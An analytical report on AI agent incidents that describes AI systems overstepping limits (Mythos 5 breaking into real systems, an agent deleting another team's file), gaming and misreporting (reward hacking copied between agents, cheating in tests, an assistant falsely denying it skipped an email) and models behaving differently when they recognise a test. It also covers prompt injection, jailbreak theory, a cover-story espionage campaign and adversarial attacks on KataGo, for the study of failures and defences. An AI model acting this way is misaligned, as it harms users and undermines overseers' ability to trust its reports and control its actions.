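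The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models more often recognised that somebody was testing their alignment, and could have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated. In both cases, the test may have partly caused the behaviour it measured.

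### When people supply the false story

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers deliberately misled Claude. They told it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and they split the work into small requests that each looked harmless. Anthropic identified the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

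The operators triggered the incident by choosing the targets and supplying the requests, and they bear most of the responsibility. The model's weakness was that it accepted a cover story it couldn't check and didn't connect the separate requests. A replay could measure how much the cover story contributed by giving the model the same requests with their real purpose stated. If the model then refused, its original compliance would have depended on both the deception and its own readiness to accept it.

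In both the spying campaign and Anthropic's security tests, someone gave a Claude model a false account of its situation, and the model went on to break into real systems. The spies misled it deliberately and the evaluators by mistake. A public database would probably list the campaign as misuse and the tests as AI failure. Those labels make sense for assigning responsibility, but they could hide a shared weakness in how the model checks what people tell it.

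### When the enemy is only expected

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the battery's software misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. None of that year's Patriot friendly-fire losses involved a false story or a hostile signal.

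The British board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to use. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic challenge. The battery was also missing communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and hadn't covered false alarms enough.

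Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, again after the system had reported a missile.

The threat of Iraqi missiles passes the but-for test, because without it the battery would not have been there, on alert and ready to shoot within a minute. The enemy also influenced the design, the training and the crew's expectations. But no Iraqi missile was approaching the battery, so the enemy did not trigger the shot.

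Broad criteria and quick firing are reasonable when missiles are common and failing to stop one could kill the crew, but dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. An engineer could replay the radar track through software with narrower criteria and see whether the classification changes. The crew's expectation of being hit was also part of the cause, and it would be much harder to reproduce.

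### What an investigator needs

Most public records can't support this kind of analysis, which helps to explain why Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in almost a quarter of the Agent Incident Registry. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses EchoLeak as an example. We can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the attacker's text for a trusted request or distinguished the two and complied anyway, and these faults would need different fixes.

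The following evidence would help to settle such questions. The list combines recommendations from that paper with those of Sidhu and colleagues.

| Evidence to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Everything the model read, with times and origins | Whether hostile text arrived before the harmful action, and from where |
| The developer's standing instructions and the user's requests | What the model had permission to do |
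| The model's reasoning, replies and actions | The order of events, and explanations worth testing |
| Logs from filters and other software around the model | Whether a safeguard failed or altered the input |
| The tools' permissions, errors and state before and after | Whether the agent misread a result or a tool returned a wrong one |
| The exact model version, settings and random seed, plus access to the model | Whether a replay reproduces the failure |
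| Records of design changes, accepted risks and approvals | Who knew about the weakness and who could have fixed it |

For the first row, the log needs a copy of what the model received, not just web addresses, because an attacker can remove planted text after it has worked or show it only to AI agents. Even a complete log can't recreate the outside world, so Anthropic and AISI both had to simulate the responses of websites and other tools in their longer replays. A model may act differently if it notices the simulation.

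Investigators also need old records. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, although it had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched around 40,000 of its own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives 30 days as Anthropic's default retention period for customers' data. If Anthropic had deleted its test records on that schedule, the January incident would probably have stayed unknown. But keeping everything is risky because agents' logs can contain private messages and passwords. The paper suggests longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that handle money, and redacted versions for ordinary reports.

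### Who gains from each explanation

The people with the best evidence usually have a stake in the answer. A developer looks better if the cause was an attacker, a dishonest user or somebody else's faulty test. The company that deployed the agent may prefer to blame the model, since that draws attention away from the permissions the company gave the agent. A user accused of misuse can claim that the agent acted on its own. Armed forces have a further reason to blame the enemy, because the loss may then be left out of their safety statistics.

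The wording of a report can change who seems to be at fault. Willison (2026) described the British incident as AISI having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. The Record attributed the actions to Anthropic's agent, "all without human instruction". Both descriptions are defensible, but they would leave readers with very different ideas of what needs fixing.

Anthropic's July reading suited its interests because it mainly blamed a faulty test environment. The September revision is more credible because it did not suit those interests. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. But it still chose the experiments and judged its own model, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its newer models do better. AISI also has a stake, since it exists to find dangerous behaviour in models. However, its own decisions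 about internet access and monitoring were among the causes here, and it acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider them.

An outside investigator can reduce this problem if it gets the same evidence. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR will also have access to employees, who may share confidential information. This wider access is important because a company can influence the conclusion by choosing which records an investigator sees, even if it doesn't alter them.

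## Does a failure forced by an attacker show how a system would fail on its own?

An engineer discovers that planted text can make an email agent send customer records to a stranger. The engineer can work on that weakness, but also wants to know whether the agent might leak the records when nobody is attacking it. People who study alignment failures face the same question on a larger scale. In the Agent Incident Registry, entries that involve an attacker, a misuser or a researcher outnumber safety failures by about four to one, so it matters a lot whether forced failures show how systems fail on their own.

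The argument that they are a guide goes like this:

1. An attacker searches for inputs on which a system departs from what its developers intended.
2. Strong optimization, which means pushing hard for a high score on some measure of success, also leads to unusual inputs. So does heavy use, because a system that handles a billion requests will receive some very odd ones.
3. Some of these inputs set off the same weaknesses that attackers exploit.
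4. Attacks therefore preview failures that would happen eventually anyway.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Attackers and ordinary users can both reach unusual inputs without reaching the same ones.

### How an opponent differs from an optimizer

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give helpful answers and trains it to get high marks from an automated grader:

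| Form | What goes wrong | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | The top answers include some that the grader overrated by chance |
| Extremal | Selection leads to cases unlike those in which the measure worked | Training produces strange answers that the grader can't judge |
| Causal | An intervention raises the score without improving what it stands for | Good answers tend to be long, so training makes answers longer but no better |
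| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | An outsider plants training text that earns high marks and advertises a product |

Regressional effects are usually mild. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the true value plus random noise. If both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores four points above average will typically be only two points more helpful than average. The developer still gets an improvement, but a smaller one than the score indicates. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, they don't occur in typical outputs, and only hard optimization produces outputs outside the typical range.

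An attacker often works by making the other effects worse. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an attacker can create an extremal effect, add to a regressional one or interfere with the causes of the score. An attacker's strange input may therefore exploit a weakness that optimization could also have reached, which is the best support for the argument's third step.

Attackers deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. An optimizer finds such an input only if it also scores well, and ordinary users encounter it only if it is common enough.

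Strong optimization also doesn't always do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when the measure's errors follow a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely good outcomes, and among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. An attack that finds one huge error doesn't show how common such errors are, so it can't show which case applies.

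The attacker can also be the trained system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" to describe a model that manipulates its own grader. The models in its experiments were too weak to do this, and the paper cautions against extending its results to models that can.

### The case against

There are three main objections to treating attacks as previews of how a system would fail on its own. First, the harmful goal was the attacker's. An agent that sends records to a thief because an email told it to has followed the wrong person's instructions, but it may have no tendency to do so unprompted. Second, the attacker's input may never arise naturally. Third, with enough effort, people can get a language model to do almost anything.

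Researchers can partly answer the objection about unnatural inputs by limiting what the attacker may do. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which two agents collect coins. An unrestricted adversary refused to collect any, so every partner scored zero and the researchers learned nothing about the partners. When they used a method that prevents self-sabotage, the adversary found real weaknesses. In a test outside the coin game, an agent that had practised only with copies of itself assumed that the two would move around each other clockwise. Its reward fell from 240 with a copy of itself to 4.6 with the adversary. A well-meaning stranger could easily go anticlockwise, so this failure is good evidence of how the agent could fail without an attacker.

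#### A theorem about eliciting behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of the third objection. They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ. The theorem guarantees that some prompt will push the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and that the prompt needs only this many sentences:

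(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The quantity β measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart. For each new sentence the bad component writes, we can divide the sentence's probability under the bad component by its probability under the good one. β is a lower limit on the average logarithm of this ratio.

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad component would produce. Each sentence is evidence that the bad component produced the text, so it increases that component's weight. After enough sentences, the model continues as if the bad component had produced everything so far.

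The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The model splits into two such components, and α is greater than zero.
- The components stay distinguishable by at least β, however long the text gets.
- The bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt.
- Nobody changes or steers the model's internal workings while it runs.

A non-zero chance of bad behaviour is not enough on its own, because a model might produce an insult once in a billion replies without containing a component that would keep insulting people.

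Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such components from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave disagreeably and used it as a stand-in. Text from the copy made the ordinary chat model disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length their theory predicted. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. These results support the mechanism, although the copy may not resemble anything inside the original.

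The formula shows why a jailbreak is poor evidence of a model's character. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, four sentences are enough to break a model whose bad component has a weight of one in a million, and seven are enough if the weight is one in a trillion. The second model is a million times less likely to behave badly without a prompt, but an attacker needs only three more sentences to break it.

The effort an attack takes also doesn't reliably show which models misbehave more often unprompted. Wolf and colleagues found hints that safety training lowers α but raises β, which was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the one without safety training. Suppose one model has an α of one in a thousand and a β of 1, and another has an α of one in a billion and a β of 5. With the same ε, the formula gives 11 sentences for the first and 5 for the second. The second model would be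 easier to break even though it almost never misbehaves unprompted.

### Testing the arguments on Go

Go is a useful test because an attacker can make only legal moves and losing is clearly a failure. Players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself.

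Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. This adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method didn't use its internal weights. The adversary kept winning even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needed to beat any human:

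| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 steps | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million steps | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million steps | 72% | 50 |

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before the capture.

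People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

A recent match shows how unusual it is for a much weaker player to beat KataGo while giving it nine stones. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He won the second game with a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Shin apparently won by playing well, but a much weaker player who wins while giving away nine stones must have found a specific blind spot.

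#### Why ordinary play hid the weakness

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years after its 2019 release, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already seen signs of it, however. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalled testing other Go programs a couple of years earlier and finding that they also misjudged ring-shaped groups.

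Wu gave a probable explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is safe, the network seems to add up liberties by passing counts from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a large ring the counts circulate, so the network counts the same liberties several times and judges a doomed group safe. Wu estimated that large rings of the dangerous kind occur naturally in under 0.1% of games, too few for training to correct the error.

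The explanation is partly wrong, or at least incomplete. Wu suspected the network's design, which passes information only between neighbouring points. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong Go program built on a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction. A ring attack beat it too. The shortage of examples remains a good explanation, because Wu noticed that KataGo's judgments of rings changed greatly within two months of rings being added to a few tenths of a percent of its practice games.

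In this case, the attack revealed a failure that could also happen without an attacker, because the weakness already existed and the same positions occasionally arise in games between human professionals. But the attack's win rate was useless for predicting how often that failure would occur in ordinary play. The adversary won 97% of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 steps, while fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand contains a suitable ring. Many of those rings are safe anyway, so KataGo's mistake wouldn't make it lose.

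The attack also gives no reason to think that KataGo tends to lose on purpose. It chose moves to win throughout, but badly misjudged one kind of position.

#### What later defences achieved

Some attacks are easy to stop. An earlier adversary by Wang and colleagues won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

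The ring attack has been much harder to remove. KataGo's team began starting a small share of practice games from ring positions in December 2022, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with a modest search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with a deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues tested that defence again on later versions and tried two more. New attacks succeeded against all three, even when the defender searched 65,536 steps per move:

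| Defence | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A vision transformer | 78% |

The defences increased the compute needed for an attack. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 steps of search, but only 4% at 4,096. Defenders learned to beat any fixed attack with fairly little compute, but they failed against small variations in the ring that a human would handle easily.

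The attacks are not a representative sample of the program's faults. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu said there are a huge number of possible ring positions and suggested that each adversary finds one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, then stops exploring. Blocking a known attack may therefore leave most of the related natural failures unfixed.

Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned a pattern that is harmless in most real games and applies it where a rule against repeating positions makes it disastrous. The shape is fairly common and only the exact order of moves is rare, so an engineer could reasonably worry more about this weakness showing up by accident.

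Wang and colleagues hoped that training against a varied population of opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports discouraging results for one version of this idea, "league" training, in a different two-player setting. A newly trained opponent still beat the league's agents about 94% of the time, close to its 91–96% win rate against agents trained in a simpler way.

Results for language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker and several defending models together, so that the attacker must keep finding new prompt injections. The defenders improved on attacks held back from training and did better than models trained against an attacker that never changed. A harder test, which the Go defences failed, is to train a new attacker against the finished defender.

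### Forecasting rare behaviour without an attacker

Developers can also estimate rare failures by extrapolating from ordinary samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query which produces a safe reply today may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*. Their method has five steps:

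1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate *p* for each query, either by running it many times or by calculating the model's probability of giving a particular harmful reply.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
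5. Extend the line. For 100,000 queries, find the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the line puts the worst query in 100 at a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 at 1%. Then −log *p* has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

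| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (from the sample) |
| 1,000 | 1% (from the sample) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 26% (forecast) |

As with repeated attacks, small chances add up, so the total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. In one experiment, they used automatically written queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Underestimates are a serious fault in a safety forecast. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

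The forecast is useful even if it is off by a factor of ten, because a developer may only need to know whether to expect a failure once a day or once a century.

Their second experiment is more relevant here because it had no attacker. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant with a certain personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the sample had made that answer more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model would do with real tools.

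The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample. That assumption can fail when people start using the model for new tasks, and attackers break it deliberately by changing their queries in response to the model. The fit also relies on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues never tested the method on more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled, and some products handle billions a day.

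A sample of 1,000 ordinary KataGo games would probably contain no dangerous rings. The ten worst positions would come from other kinds of mistake, so extrapolating from them would not predict this one. An adversary found this weakness by searching for a way to win.

Searching for failures has the opposite fault. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer can find cases too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss real failures by searching in the wrong place. The two methods therefore work best together, with attacks used to find weaknesses and ordinary samples used to estimate how often they matter.

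### What to infer from a successful attack

An attack that works repeatedly is good evidence that a weakness exists. Developers don't need to show that the input would occur in ordinary use before fixing the weakness, especially if other attackers can use the same input.

It is weaker evidence of how often the weakness appears unforced. That rate has two parts:

unforced failure rate = share of ordinary inputs that reach the weakness × chance of failure once there

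An attack can help estimate how often a system fails on a certain kind of input, but estimating how often that input occurs requires records of ordinary use. For KataGo, Wu put that frequency at under 0.1%. For the email agent, the engineer could search a sample of real messages for sentences that resemble the planted instruction, such as a customer asking a colleague to forward a file. If one message in 200 contains such a sentence and the agent wrongly obeys 10% of them, it will fail about once in 2,000 messages with no attacker involved.

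A successful attack is poor evidence of propensity, meaning how readily a model does something when nobody is forcing it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is prone to leaking data. If an attacker can break 100% of prone models and 95% of the others, a successful attack raises that chance only to 10.5%. If the model instead leaks data in a test with no attacker, which 20% of prone models would do but only 1% of the others, the chance rises from 10% to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the replays of the 2026 laboratory incidents, in which no attacker supplied a harmful goal, are much better evidence of propensity than a jailbreak is.

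An attack can still reveal something about a model's own tendencies if the model does more than the attacker asked. Suppose planted text tells an agent to delete a file, and the agent deletes it and then tells the user that the file is still there. If the planted text didn't also ask for a false report, the agent lied without being told to, and an investigator should check whether it also lies about files it deletes by accident.

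## Which kinds of alignment failure can these records document?

Attack records are good evidence of some alignment failures, such as confusing data with instructions, but they reveal very little about failures that come from goals a model picked up in training. Telling these failures apart requires a classification. Several exist, and they differ in where they put an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

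### Where does a hijacked agent belong?

Google DeepMind's classification comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They distinguish four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user instructs the AI to cause harm.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

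Suppose an email assistant obeys planted text and forwards private messages to a thief. This isn't misuse as defined, because the user is innocent. It could be a mistake if the model took the text for the user's request, but Shah and colleagues describe mistakes as having no adversary. It could be misalignment if the model knew its developer would object, though their idea of "knowing" is very broad and includes biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct. They warn that the areas overlap and don't cover everything, and a hijacked agent seems to fall into one of the gaps. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had already drawn the missing distinction between a malicious user, who tries to make a chatbot break its rules, and a malicious third party, who plants text for somebody else's assistant.

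The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy records who acted (a human or an AI), whether they intended the outcome, and whether it happened before or after deployment. An analyst could file the email theft as a human's intentional act or as an AI's unintentional one, depending on which the analyst treats as the cause.

Microsoft has a longer list for people who build and test agents. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a version that covered both safety and security failures. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes in June. One is goal hijacking, in which hostile instructions that look like part of the job redirect an agent without fully taking it over. The email theft fits this category quite well.

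The revision drew on a year of red-teaming, in which Microsoft's staff attacked working agents. Six of the seven new modes involve an attack by definition. The seventh, an agent revealing details of its own design, matters mainly because it helps attackers. Accidents may have been just as varied that year, but red-teaming wasn't a way to find them.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released a top ten list for agentic applications in December 2025. Kumar and colleagues applied it to the Agent Incident Registry. Under their rules, the theft would count as "Agent Goal Hijack", and probably also as "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". Most records have more than one label, and the 451 that fit the list have 964 between them.

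Their rule for "Rogue Agents" covers any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope, including one operated by an adversary. A misaligned agent and a criminal's tool can therefore get the same label. Another 36 records fit no category on the list. Most of these are failures of perception or planning in machines that don't use generative AI. A drone that mistakes a puddle for a vehicle would presumably fit no category either.

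| Classification | What it sorts by | Where the email theft goes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Which actor, if any, has bad intent | No clear place |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who acted, with what intent and when | Human and intentional, or AI and unintentional |
| Microsoft | How an agent can fail | Goal hijacking |
| OWASP, as applied by Kumar and colleagues | The mechanism, with several labels allowed | Agent Goal Hijack, plus others |

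The classifications disagree because they have different purposes. Shah and colleagues want to group risks that need similar defences, while Microsoft wants to give testers a list of things to try. Classifications of prompt injection also disagree. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and found that they sort by incompatible criteria, such as the delivery route or the type of damage. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) sorts by the attacker's access to the agent, so planted text is classed under "external adversary" whatever the model does after reading it.

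Two analysts who use different classification schemes can count the same event differently, one as an attack and the other as a case of a misaligned agent.

### What carries over

The verdicts below are judgements about whether a mechanism seen under attack is good evidence of failures that happen without an attacker. The second column uses Google DeepMind's areas.

| Mechanism | Likely area without an attacker | Does it transfer? | Reason |
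|---|---|---|---|
| The model treats data as instructions | Mistake | Likely | Ordinary documents contain instructions too |
| The agent has more access than it needs | Mistake or misalignment | Likely | Access determines the possible damage, whatever caused the action |
| The user gets a misleading report | Mistake or misalignment | Likely | The user is equally unable to check it |
| The system misreads what its sensors show | Mistake | Likely | Natural scenes can cause the same error |
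| People approve what they should have stopped | Mistake or misalignment | Likely | Reviewers get tired or trust the machine too much in both cases |
| The model's goals conflict | Misalignment | In part | The conflict is real, but the attacker chose a version that the model gets wrong |
| The model pursues a task recklessly | Misalignment | In part | The attacker supplies the goal but often leaves the means to the model |
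| The model acquired a harmful goal in training | Misalignment | Little or none | The attacker's goal is enough to explain the behaviour |
| The model deceives on its own initiative | Misalignment | Little or none | The attacker usually asked for the deception |
| The model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching | Misalignment | Little or none | Testing this requires comparing watched and unwatched runs |

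Attack records are most useful for studying the failures that worry Shah and colleagues least. The mechanisms that transfer best can all cause plain mistakes, which Shah and colleagues leave out of their plan because they expect standard engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. The three mechanisms that hardly transfer are all forms of misalignment, one of the two areas the researchers concentrate on.

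#### The stronger cases

There is good evidence from both sides about failures of human oversight. Microsoft found in its red-teaming that getting around human approval was the most consistently exploited failure. The testers wore reviewers down with repeated requests or split a harmful plan into steps that each looked too minor to review.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes a case in which nobody attacked the software. A company that ran English tests for immigrants to the UK used voice recognition to detect people who had sent someone else to take the test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have made the staff doubt it. Two reviewers had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas based on the results. These reviewers probably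 trusted the software too much, whereas Microsoft's testers exploited reviewers' tiredness. Watching for reviewers who agree with nearly everything would help with both problems.

Misleading context also causes problems whether or not there is an attacker. Microsoft's new list includes "session context contamination", in which an adversary introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning. In the British incident of July 2026, Mythos 5 biased its own later reasoning in much the same way by writing in its notes that real people were simulated.

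Agents can mislead one another by accident too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The teammate's work unintentionally steered the other agents much as planted text might.

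#### The weaker cases

Records of attacks only partly show how a model handles conflicts between goals in ordinary use. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) lists exploiting conflicting norms as one of four main kinds of prompt attack. For instance, an attacker might claim that a patient will die unless the model reveals how to make a restricted drug. Real nurses also ask urgent questions about dangerous drugs, so the same conflict can arise without an attacker. But an attacker can try 50 versions of the story and keep the one that works, so a successful attack is weak evidence of how the model handles a typical nurse's question.

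Recklessness is similar. If planted text tells an agent to fetch a file and the agent breaks into a colleague's account to get it, the agent itself chose that method. But the 2026 laboratory incidents, which had no attacker, are better evidence of recklessness.

Even tests designed to detect the failures in the last three rows of the table have trouble doing so. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing whether three Claude models from 2025 would commit sabotage during simulated work at an AI company. AISI points out that such a test has to establish whether a model will misbehave, which is harder than establishing whether it can. It found no sabotage, but the models could tell the alignment tests from ordinary work when asked, and a capable model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Records of attacks can't show whether a model would misbehave unprompted,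 because in an attack somebody asked for the harm.

### The email that the summary left out

A single record can provide evidence of several kinds of alignment failure. In one scenario from Gray Swan's contest, for example, planted text contains instructions for an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages.

Suppose the assistant obeys and replies that nothing is urgent. The user then asks whether it skipped anything, and it says no.

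| What happened | Where it came from | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wanted the message hidden | The attacker's goal | Nothing about the model's goals |
| The assistant obeyed text inside an email | The model's conduct | Confusing data with instructions |
| It marked the message as read without approval | The model's conduct, using access its owner had granted | Excessive permissions |
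| It reported that nothing was urgent | The attacker's request, in the model's words | A misleading report that the user couldn't detect |
| It denied skipping anything | The model's conduct, as far as the record shows | Possibly deception on its own initiative |

The false summary is weak evidence against the model's character, even though it looks like the most damning part. If the deadline was the only urgent message, a summary that left it out was almost bound to be false. The contest also required concealment, so participants had an incentive to write text that produced it. A collection of their successful attacks will therefore contain many false summaries, even if the models never hide anything unprompted.

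The denial is more interesting because the planted text contained no instruction to deny anything. But the denial doesn't prove that the assistant chose to deceive. The assistant may have read "leave it out" as covering later questions too, or it may have answered carelessly.

An investigator could use the record to design a test that needs no attacker. They could let an ordinary software fault drop an urgent email from the summary, make sure the assistant can see the fault in its log, and ask the same question. If the assistant still denies skipping anything, the false denial doesn't depend on planted text. If it admits the omission every time, the original denial probably came from the attack.

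### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Several collections record agents misbehaving with no attacker involved, including the 92 safety failures in the Agent Incident Registry. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, describes the largest, which has 3,607 reports drawn from users' public complaints on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled the reports, and nobody has verified the events.

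Despite the project's name, only 6% of the reports concern reward hacking. Overeagerness is the most common label, at 43%, and 17% of the reports describe destructive actions. "Other misalignment" also accounts for 43%, so the categories evidently don't fit a large share of the complaints. About 79% of the reports involve negligible or minor harm, and 121 (3.4%) involve severe harm. Only 15 mention hidden backdoors, but users can't report a backdoor they haven't found. The collection therefore misses concealed failures, as attack records do, although here no attacker is hiding them.

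METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more selective. It covers 44 events in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scored each event for overreach and deception, and 25 (57%) involve both. That share may not hold for misbehaving agents in general, because METR included only cases in which the agent clearly and deliberately disregarded the user.

Tests can provide the denominators that these collections lack. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to, either by going outside the task's scope or by breaking an explicit rule. According to ifeng's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. These are minimum estimates because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every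 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that, when asked afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

#### Gray Swan's cheating tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is the widest comparison between models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

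Scores vary very widely across the 20 models. Some of the scores below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
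| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

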